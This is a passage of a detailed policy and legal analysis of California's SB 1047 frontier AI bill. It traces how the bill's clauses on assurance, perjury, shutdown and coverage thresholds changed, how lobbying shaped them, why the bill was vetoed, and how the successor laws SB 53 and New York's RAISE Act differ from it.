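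The committee also needed a definition of AI, so its staff worked with Wiener and others to combine one from NIST with one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The analysis cites an explanation of the OECD definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues. Researchers can therefore affect a law through work they did for another body before anyone has written the bill.

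The April version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that performed about as well as one trained with that much computing power "in 2024". Because training methods improve, the bill could eventually have covered a cheap model that matched the best performance of 2024. According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, the drafters had meant to remove "in 2024", and Wiener had agreed to do so. But without a date, it was unclear which model to use for the comparison. The committee also asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". By July, the bill no longer included the performance test, and it covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million.

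The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry groups against the bill, pointed out a more basic problem with an exemption in early versions. A developer could avoid most of the duties by showing that a model would have no hazardous capabilities, but had to determine this before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption. The Chamber's objection therefore helped make the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks.

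The Chamber also said that the rule prevented developers "from training frontier models altogether", which was a misreading. A developer who could not rule out hazardous capabilities only failed to qualify for an exemption. According to the Senate committee's summary, that developer could still train the model after putting the listed safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

The privacy committee's staff found several loopholes that a researcher might well have missed. The bill excluded "a computing cluster" from its definition of a developer, and the staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. The bill also exempted most copies of a model without requiring that somebody else own them, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. A hostile lawyer would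 look for loopholes like these, which do not depend on how the model works.

Some of the staff's legal worries were less convincing. The bill required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff consulted a dictionary, which associated refraining with resisting a passing impulse, and argued that developers might only have to try their best. A court would probably have read the phrase as an ordinary prohibition, but the staff made that explicit, which had no downside. They also worried that the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed many people, because its maker could have used a knife instead. That part of the bill probably would not have covered the robot anyway, since it applied only to damage of at least $500 million.

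The staff had to find some of their own technical evidence. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for it. That was nearly a third of the computing power that would bring a new model under the bill. If the fine-tuning used less, the original developer stayed responsible. To judge whether this threshold was realistic, the staff compared how much text it takes to train a model with how much it takes to change a model's behavior. A leak posted on Twitter suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), while OpenAI's documentation indicated that roughly 200,000, about 65 million times fewer, could begin to change how a model behaved.

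The staff warned that the leak might not be reliable, and concluded that nobody yet knew how much fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous. They therefore let a state agency update the thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million cost requirement. This seems sensible given the uncertainty. But it is a little surprising that a committee considering a bill co-sponsored by an AI research group had to rely on a leak from Twitter for one of its main technical points.

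### When researchers joined the argument

The official analyses named researchers months before most of those researchers said anything about the bill. Both committees quoted the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed the first, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the second. The two documents gave legislators a reason to act, but they predated the bill and could not help anyone choose between versions of a clause.

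A letter from AI company employees had a clearer connection to the bill's text. In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published on 4 June 2024, current and former employees said that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The privacy committee opened its analysis with the letter two weeks later, and Wiener promised to expand the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The 3 July text protected employees who warned about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. It also barred companies from using employment terms to silence them. Wiener might have made these changes anyway, since the bill already had a narrower whistleblower clause. But the letter described a problem its signatories knew from work, and the law could address it without settling any difficult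 technical question.

Most people began paying attention only in about May, when the Senate was close to passing the bill. Researchers such as Bengio, Ng and Li published most of their essays and public letters about it in the months that followed. By then the text had already changed several times. The Senate could still vote on the Assembly's changes but would not hold another round of policy hearings, so late critics were left with Wiener, the Assembly and the governor to persuade.

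Li's article had the widest reach. According to Astral Codex Ten, both a letter from members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill cited it prominently, and Pelosi introduced Li as someone "viewed as California's top AI academic". The article's best-known claim was about the legal scope of the shutdown duty. Li's reputation in computer vision made her worth hearing on how the duty would affect open research, but it gave Pelosi no reason to trust her on the legal question.

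People on both sides also questioned researchers' motives. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill, had invested in Li's company. Hendrycks faced similar accusations, and the blog says he gave up about $20 million in AI company equity in response. A researcher's financial interest is a reason to check their claims about a clause against its text, but it doesn't make those claims wrong.

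### Anthropic's letter and the Attorney General

The best-documented case of an AI company changing the bill began on 23 July 2024. Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks with a list of proposed amendments, the Los Angeles Times reported. Wicks could still get the text changed because she chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was to decide on the bill three weeks later.

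In the letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made substantial changes. The company wanted to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Developers would write their own safety plans instead of taking precautions the state had chosen in advance. They would be held responsible if they caused a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to write good plans.

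In June, Wiener had already promised the privacy committee that he would rework enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The resulting 3 July text made any failure to meet the safety duties unlawful and let the Attorney General sue. The table compares the two main remedies in that text with those in the California Legislature's final version.

| Remedy against a developer | Text of 3 July | Final text |
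|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For "a violation that occurs on or after January 1, 2026" | For a violation from that date that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", harms or takes property, or is "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" |
| Court order (injunction) | Only for a model "that has caused death or bodily harm", has harmed or taken property, or is an imminent risk | "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no such condition |

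Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to run a test before releasing a model, then skips it. Nobody is hurt and there is no imminent danger. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation. But no court could have ordered the developer to run the test, because the limit on injunctions applied to all of them, including orders to modify, shut down or delete a model.

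The amendment made it harder for the state to punish a violation before it caused harm, but easier to get a court to stop one. Under the final text, the Attorney General could not have obtained the penalty, because the violation had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk, but could have asked a court to order the developer to run the test. A developer who ignored the order would have risked punishment for contempt of court.

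Under the amendment, the Attorney General could therefore sue even if no catastrophe had happened or was about to happen. Injunctions required no harm, and neither did fines for certain violations by auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Other penalties did require harm, but one injury or some property damage could be enough. That is far less than the "critical harm" that the bill was mainly about, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave.

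The texts also help settle the earlier disagreement between Wiener and Brookings, who had both set out to correct other people's mistakes about the bill. Wiener said on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue only after a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. The privacy committee's analysis from two weeks earlier describes a civil penalty with no such condition, so Brookings was right that the state could act before any harm. But Brookings went too far in saying that the August amendment removed this power, since the state could still seek injunctions.

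In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) correctly said that the Attorney General "retains broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief", even before any harm. The company considered this power much narrower than the earlier ones, but still "a vector for overreach". "Retains" is slightly misleading, because the July text that Anthropic first complained about had allowed injunctions only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. The final bill gave the Attorney General more freedom to seek injunctions.

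Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reported. He still had reservations about other provisions. The August amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, including the power to set binding requirements for auditors. Amodei saw that power as another route to enforcement before any harm, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

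Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Some people who worried about AI risk disliked the original proposal for deterrence. In the forum comment *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, a reader called it "particularly concerning" to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding how they should prevent them. A penalty after a large enough catastrophe may be of little use, because the company might be unable to pay for the damage and the victims might be dead.

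Opponents did not change their minds either. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the amendments had made the bill more flexible and clearer, but that "substantial problems" remained in its basic design. The disagreement was mainly about policy, so better drafting could not have resolved it.

Anthropic got part of what it asked for, but we can infer little from this about what a researcher could have achieved alone. The company had policy staff and a direct commercial interest, and it drew attention because it built the models in question. Its public position was also valuable to Wiener, who needed at least one major developer that did not oppose the bill. An independent researcher could also identify a clause, propose a replacement and send it to whoever can still make the change, but would have less to offer in return.

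### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, shortly before the deadline. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not. In his veto letter, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

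Astral Codex Ten doubted that "a single person in the world" actually believed Newsom's explanation. The blog argued that supporters had excluded small models from the bill to reassure opponents who feared rules for such models. But the industry coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument as Newsom in April, before his veto letter, when it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The coalition may not have wanted a law that covered those models.

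The objection is also partly technical. A model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger, and the bill's supporters accepted that the threshold would need updating. Whether an imperfect threshold is better than none is a policy question. A threshold that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if it covers others with little burden. Supporters had chosen to cover expensive models so that start-ups and academic researchers would not have to comply.

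The blog preferred a political explanation. It named wealthy investors who opposed the bill, including Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Its sources were anonymous and had just lost, so their account of the governor's motives deserves some caution. Still, it is hard to identify a drafting change that would have saved the bill, because the committees had already corrected many of its legal defects and Newsom said he objected to its basic approach.

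### SB 53 and the laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on AI. Its leaders were Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former justice of the California Supreme Court. The bill's supporters were annoyed because Li had been one of its most prominent opponents. But technical researchers and a senior lawyer were now leading work on the same report instead of arguing through open letters. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its chief global affairs officer.

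The group reported in June 2025 and favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener was already working on a new bill, SB 53, with Encode and Economic Security California Action again among its sponsors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the report to propose amendments that would require developers to publish capability thresholds, say when a model had crossed one, and document what they had done about it. The committee also proposed a revenue test, because a threshold based only on computing power might cover smaller start-ups. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

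| Legal device | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Annual outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Reporting a serious incident | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, with a 24-hour limit for imminent threats |
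| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept, with narrower coverage |
| CalCompute | Included | Kept |
| Civil penalty against a developer | Only after harm or with an imminent risk | For failing to comply |

In its second letter on SB 1047, in August 2024, Anthropic complained about the customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. SB 53 dropped the customer checks, relaxed the deadline in most cases and narrowed the whistleblower protections, and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter may not have caused these changes, since other companies had raised similar complaints and the expert group had reported in the meantime.

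SB 53 brought back penalties that can apply before any harm occurs. The California Legislature's summary of the bill describes a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the Attorney General enforces, and does not make it depend on an injury or an imminent threat. Anthropic had strongly opposed this kind of enforcement in 2024.

The difference is probably in the duties the bills set for developers. SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a developer had failed to take reasonable care, and a court would have had to decide which precautions were good enough. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents on time. A developer can usually know in advance whether it has complied, so penalties are easier to predict and harder for an official to abuse. But a developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it.

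Before the shutdown provision was dropped altogether, the privacy committee proposed that developers should only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. It noted that SB 53, "unlike SB 1047", did not require them to be able to. Disclosure would have given the public some information without the state having to decide what counted as shutting down a model that other people had already downloaded.

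Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and had worked in the technology industry. The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. To get her signature, Bores had to give up the prohibition, one of the act's strongest provisions, but the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed.

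Other proposals revived the outside checks that SB 53 had left out. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813, from the same year, originally went further. It would have let private expert bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some injury lawsuits. That would have given technical experts more legal influence than under SB 1047, since their judgment of a developer's precautions could have affected whether an injured person won in court.

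## Four disputed provisions of SB 1047

Most public claims about the text of SB 1047 concerned four provisions, which determined how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe, what could happen to an officer who signed a wrong certificate, whether open models needed an off switch, and which developers the bill covered. Brookings examined the same four and accused opponents of misrepresenting them, though it found the off switch a less clear case. The bill's wording on the day each claim was made supports most of what Brookings wrote, but it also shows that Brookings and the bill's supporters made mistakes.

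### How sure a developer had to be

SB 1047 did not require developers to guarantee that their models were safe, though this was disputed. Researchers at Caltech wrote an open letter against the bill, and Brookings quotes them as calling something like a guarantee "virtually impossible". They were right about machine learning, since testers struggle to find everything a large language model can do, and nobody can rule out every use that strangers might make of it.

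| Version of the bill | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | For an exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability; for its safety plan, "reasonable assurance" |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" for both, which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" |
| Late June | "Reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
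| Final text | A plan that met its duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model |

According to Brookings, the Caltech letter appeared while the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly ruled out reading that as a guarantee. The California Legislature added that definition on 5 June and dropped the whole standard in August, so the letter must date from the weeks in between. If the researchers thought the bill demanded a guarantee, they misread it. By late June it required only reasonable assurance that the risk was not unreasonable, so a developer could comply despite some doubt and some remaining risk. For example, a developer might find that its model added little to what people could already learn about biological weapons, and then add safeguards and monitoring. It would not have had to prove that nobody would ever misuse the model, which it could not do.

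Critics had a better case in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes the original test for what later became the exemption. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Despite the word "reasonably", that sounds much like proving a negative. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model", which would make the test nearly impossible to pass. That was a reasonable technical reading of the clause.

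A developer that failed the test still lost only its exemption. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated the test and presented an optional exemption as a duty.

After the exemption was removed in June, the critics' best argument concerned models that other people had modified. The developer's assurance extended to copies that others had fine-tuned using less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the model within that range, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." "Guaranteeing" was loose language, but the critics deserve some allowance for using it, because the staff used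 it too, even though they supported the bill and were rewriting it at the time.

"Reasonable assurance" also had no settled meaning for AI models. Auditors use the phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. A court could have adopted that meaning, and the safety tests of 2024 might not have provided that much confidence.

Some supporters made the opposite mistake. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, said that reasonable assurance is a legal term for "you jumped through the right number of hoops". He expected the hoops to be the tests that leading companies already ran, or those recommended by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Passing such tests would have helped. But the assurance had to be about the model's safety, so a developer that ran all the usual tests and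 got an alarming result would not have had it.

Alexander also described only the easier of two standards. When he wrote, the bill was before the Senate and required the safety plan to provide reasonable assurance, but a developer seeking the exemption still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. He did not mention the second standard, which was the main worry of people concerned about having to prove a negative.

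In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. This shifted the standard from confidence about a result to how a developer behaves. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety, and suspects that the talk of guarantees helped cause it.

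Opponents barely adjusted their argument to the new wording. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition complained that developers would have to provide "'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". "Care that" something won't happen makes little sense, and the sentence reads as though somebody had replaced "assurance" with "care" in an old draft. The coalition then quoted eight members of Congress on the difficulty of certifying "certain outcomes", but the final bill required a developer to submit a statement that it had complied, not to certify how its model would turn out.

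The coalition could have made a stronger argument from the final text. The California Legislature kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the bill's official summary of that ban does not mention whether the developer took care. Under a literal reading, a developer could take every sensible precaution and still violate the ban because of a danger it had failed to find. A court might have read the ban less strictly by considering which risks the developer could have known about, but the ban is the closest the final bill came to requiring developers to achieve a result rather than to take care.

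### When a wrong certificate is perjury

The perjury clause expanded between April and late June. The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to swear only to the basis for its claim that a model was safe enough to be exempt from most duties. By late June, a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certificate of compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The developer also had to submit a certificate within 30 days of releasing a model. The bill was in roughly this form when, according to Transformer, Y Combinator's letter warned of jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

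To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must prove that the person willfully made a false statement under oath or penalty of perjury, knowing it was false. The statement must also be material, meaning that it could affect the matter at hand. If the chief technology officer of an AI company signs a certificate that turns out to be wrong, the error alone does not prove perjury.

She may have made an honest error. An engineer misplaced a decimal point in a test result, and she believed the report after checking it with ordinary care. The certificate is false and perhaps material, but she has not committed perjury because she did not know it was false.

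The person who signs a company's certification may also make a wrong forecast. For example, she might swear that the company considers a serious cyberattack unlikely, and six months later somebody might use the model to shut down part of the power grid. She would be guilty of perjury only if she had privately expected the attack and sworn otherwise. Y Combinator's warning that developers could be jailed in this situation was therefore a misreading of the bill, as Wiener (2024) had replied.

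It is hard to say whether an officer who signed the certificate without reading it would have committed perjury. She would not have known whether it was true, and California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. A court might still have acquitted an officer who lazily but sincerely trusted her staff. Supporters who said that mistakes could never be perjury tended not to address this case.

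The June text made careless signing riskier by requiring the certificate to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or knowingly make a false statement about her review.

The clearest case of perjury is a deliberate lie. For example, the company's tests show that its model gives working instructions for a weapon, and the officer, who knows this, swears that the tests found nothing. To convict her, the prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the results.

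Alexander defended the clause by saying that he signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong. The comparison works well for honest errors and forecasts. He also called the clause the government's way of saying that "it's on the honor system". That description is too relaxed, because perjury is a felony and a jury can learn from a company's emails what an officer believed when she signed.

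Andreessen Horowitz was more careful than Y Combinator, at least at first. Its web page *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state could lead to jail, which is correct if the misrepresentation is deliberate. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it also argued that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". Omitting a remote danger is not perjury unless the officer knows that the omission makes her statement false.

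The firm's practical objection was better. The certificate had to cover the harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the safety plan would not prevent them. Because these are matters of judgment, lawyers would have told officers to list every danger they could imagine. The state would then have received long documents that gave it little idea which dangers the company took seriously.

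Critics still had reason to fear an ambitious prosecutor. The elements of the offence protect a defendant at trial, but an investigation can do a company and its officers great harm before then. After a disaster, prosecutors would be under pressure to charge somebody, and every email in which an engineer had expressed doubts would look like evidence of knowledge. The bill reserved its civil cases for the Attorney General, but perjury is an ordinary crime, so any of the state's 58 county district attorneys could have charged it. However, Brookings points out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even fewer convictions, because it is hard to prove what someone knew.

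In August, Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties for false statements. Brookings doubts that this made much difference, because perjury convictions are rare. The change probably would have mattered to the people signing the statements, who would no longer have risked prison.

### Whether open models needed an off switch

The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. This worried people who release open models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

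In the April version, full shutdown meant stopping a model and all its copies on machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, so, taken literally, this covered everybody's copies. Alexander listed the open-source objection among the "dumb" ones because the bill "specifically says" that the duty applied only to copies still in the company's possession. In a footnote he quoted the wording, agreed that it was "a little ambiguous", and relied on a report in the magazine Asterisk that Wiener's office intended the narrower meaning. The office's answer was useful for predicting the next amendment, but a court would have given little weight to one legislator's private explanation.

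Brookings makes the same mistake about this period when it states that versions before 20 June "had unambiguously required developer control of the model". The April text did not, and open-source developers' alarm at it was understandable.

The Legislature narrowed the definition of full shutdown on 5 June. It replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that somebody had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presents this exception as a response to the open-source developers. It covered open models because anyone who downloads one gets the same licence automatically, but few programmers would have recognised that from the wording. The Chamber of Commerce seems right to have called the exclusions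 "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

The privacy committee's staff then tried to simplify the clause. Their definition, which took effect on 20 June, dropped the exception for licences and had three items: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The staff thought this solved the problem and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory lists the same three items.

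In early August, Fei-Fei Li claimed that the bill's "kill switch" would kill open-source AI. The wording at the time counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. On one reading, a developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. If a company released a covered model and a university in Norway downloaded a copy, the company would not control that copy and so would have no duty to be able to shut it down.

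But the Norwegian copy also met the definition of a covered model, which was an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The drafters wrote "controlled by a developer" in one item but left it out of the item directly above, which dealt with covered models. Courts often presume that such a difference is deliberate. On this reading Li was right, and no developer of a large open model could have complied.

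A court would probably have rejected Li's reading. Under that reading, a company would have had to be able to stop an untouched copy in Norway but not a modified one, which makes no sense, and the committee's analysis shows that the staff did not intend this. But a developer would have had to accept the risk that a court would disagree before spending more than $100 million on a model. Li had found a real drafting defect, or at least had described its worst consequence. Brookings, which quotes both phrases, also declines to call her claim a plain misrepresentation.

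The final text fixed the problem for open models by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer". It also changed the introduction from "any of the following" to "all of the following", which removed an argument that would have helped the companies. Under the June wording, a developer might have claimed that it could carry out a full shutdown if it could stop just one of the three things, such as training.

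Li's wider fear had a firmer basis in the bill's safety duty. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model could do enormous damage without its safeguards, a jury might decide that publishing it was not reasonable care. Changing the shutdown clause would not have removed that possibility. Alexander accepted that the bill might one day stop companies from openly releasing their most dangerous models, and thought that sounded good. According to CalChamber (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill, feared that its treatment of open source would have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness." Here the two sides disagreed about policy, and each had a defensible view of what the bill would do.

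### Which developers the bill covered

Early versions of the bill had a serious gap in how they treated modified models. Through May, the bill counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only models trained "entirely independently". If company A had published a covered model and company B had spent $80 million on further training that made it far more capable, the result would still have been a derivative of A's model. A would have remained responsible for safeguards against its misuse, and B would have escaped most of the bill's requirements.

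Critics correctly noticed this. Alexander treated it as an unlikely edge case in which a developer would have to trust a judge to say "no, that's stupid", though he agreed that the drafters should clarify it. However, the text fairly clearly required the result that the judge was supposed to reject. On 20 May, Wiener (2024) published a letter that acknowledged "thoughtful, good faith concerns" about the bill and invited amendments. The 5 June version treated a model as new once the fine-tuning had used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original.

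Two weeks later, the privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, since 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25, but they move apart for larger models. If the original model took 4 × 10^26 operations, its developer would have remained responsible under the percentage test until someone else had added 10^26, whereas the fixed test transferred responsibility after less than a third of that amount.

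In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings lists this objection among the misrepresentations of the bill and attributes it to a misunderstanding of the word "developer". But on 2 August the fine-tuning provision had a threshold for computing power but not for cost, so the firm was right that training costs made no difference. The Legislature added a $10 million cost threshold later that month.

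The firm then wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The safety duties fell on developers, and a person who fine-tuned a model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A smaller modification produced a derivative but did not make the person responsible for it a developer.

The firm also counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B as existing models above the 3 × 10^25 threshold, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and a newly trained model had to pass 10^26 to be covered. To show that start-ups would reach the $100 million line, the firm cited companies that had raised more than that from investors. The $100 million line applied to the computing cost of training a single model,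 which is usually much less than a company's total funding.

Wiener oversimplified in the other direction when he wrote that the bill "doesn't apply to startups". It had no exemption for start-ups, so it would have covered any that trained a large enough model, though very few would have done so.

The final thresholds are easier to judge with examples. Assume that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so that each $1 million buys 10^24.

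The bill would not have covered a university laboratory that trained its own model with $2 million of computing, which is 2% of either threshold for a new model. The bill valued computing power at market prices, so free time on a supercomputer would have counted, but the laboratory would still have needed more than $100 million worth. It could also have downloaded a covered model and studied it without taking on any duties. A state university might have been exempt even if it trained a very large model, because developers had to be "persons", and Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) quotes a definition of the term that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Researchers at several University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, but their realistic worry was losing access to other people's open models.

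A start-up that spends $3 million fine-tuning an open covered model is not a developer under the final text, because it spends less than the $10 million threshold and the money buys only 3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold. At this price of computing, it would not have been a developer under the July text either. But if computing became 90% cheaper, the same $3 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the start-up would have been a developer under the July text but not under the final one. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the missing cost threshold was therefore justified, and the August amendment solved the problem.

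The amendment seems to have created another problem. The final definition of a derivative included copies that somebody had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". The drafters presumably meant to include cheaper fine-tuning too. As written, the start-up's $3 million version cost too little to count as either a new covered model or a derivative. The same was true of a copy whose safeguards somebody had removed with $2.50 of fine-tuning, even though such copies were one of the main dangers. A different clause would still have required the original developer to assess the risk of later modifications, and a court might well have corrected the error. It resembles the loopholes that the privacy committee's staff had found in June, but there was little time left for anyone to catch this one.

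If a large developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million, the model would pass both thresholds and the bill would cover it. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the ban on unsafe models mentioned commercial and public use but not private use, which left it unclear whether the ban applied to models that companies used in-house. The final text covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the developer could not have avoided its duties by using the model only in-house. However, if computing became 60% cheaper, an identical model would cost $80 million to train and fall outside the bill, though it would be just as dangerous. People who wanted a stricter law therefore had more reason than start-ups to object to the cost threshold.

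### Sorting the claims

The table applies the distinction between misreadings, defensible readings of unclear text, and disagreements about policy or enforcement. A few claims were simply correct.

| Claim | Who made it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse a model | R Street Institute's coalition | Misreading |
| The exemption test was nearly impossible to pass | AI Alliance | Defensible reading |
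| Reasonable assurance means jumping through the right hoops | Astral Codex Ten | Misreading, though standard tests would have helped |
| Failing to anticipate misuse could mean jail | Y Combinator | Misreading |
| A prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause | Various critics | Disagreement about enforcement |
| The shutdown duty would reach downloaded open models | Li | Defensible reading in August, though probably not the one a court would adopt |
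| Early versions clearly limited shutdown to the developer's copies | Brookings, Astral Codex Ten | Misreading |
| The bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost | Andreessen Horowitz | Correct about cost on 2 August, but it left out the computing threshold |
| Anyone who modified a covered model was subject to the law | Andreessen Horowitz | Misreading |
| "Budding coders" must predict every use of their models | Li | Misreading |

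The table omits the Caltech letter because Brookings quotes only two words of it. Those words are correct if the researchers were describing a guarantee, but wrong if they were describing what the bill required. Readers would need the rest of the sentence to tell which they meant.

Li's claim about open models depended on a difficult drafting question, but her claim about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", as Brookings reports it, could be checked just by reading the bill's thresholds. She might have meant that coders would suffer if large companies stopped releasing open models. That would have been a fair prediction, but it is different from saying that coders would have to predict how people might use the models they built.

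Several of the writers had something at stake. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, and it had also invested in Li's company. Y Combinator invests in start-ups. Wiener wanted his bill to pass. The errors mostly favored the interests of whoever made them, but knowing those interests doesn't help much in identifying which claims were wrong. Andreessen Horowitz's letter, for example, contained several bad misreadings but also one of the more useful corrections.

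The journalist Garrison Lovely went further and accused the firm of lying. His *Lies and deception* notes that the firm had earlier told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their answers, was "resolved", a claim that one of its partners later retracted. That is a good reason to check what the firm says, but it does not show that the firm knew its reading of SB 1047 was wrong, and some of that reading was right. Lovely also names two critics of the bill, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who he thinks argued in good faith.

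## Liability for harm caused by AI models

People who argued over SB 1047's clauses also disagreed more broadly about what developers owe to people whom their models hurt. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm caused by other people using their models. Some supporters thought the bill changed little because injured people could already sue. Each side was partly right about tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others wrongfully caused.

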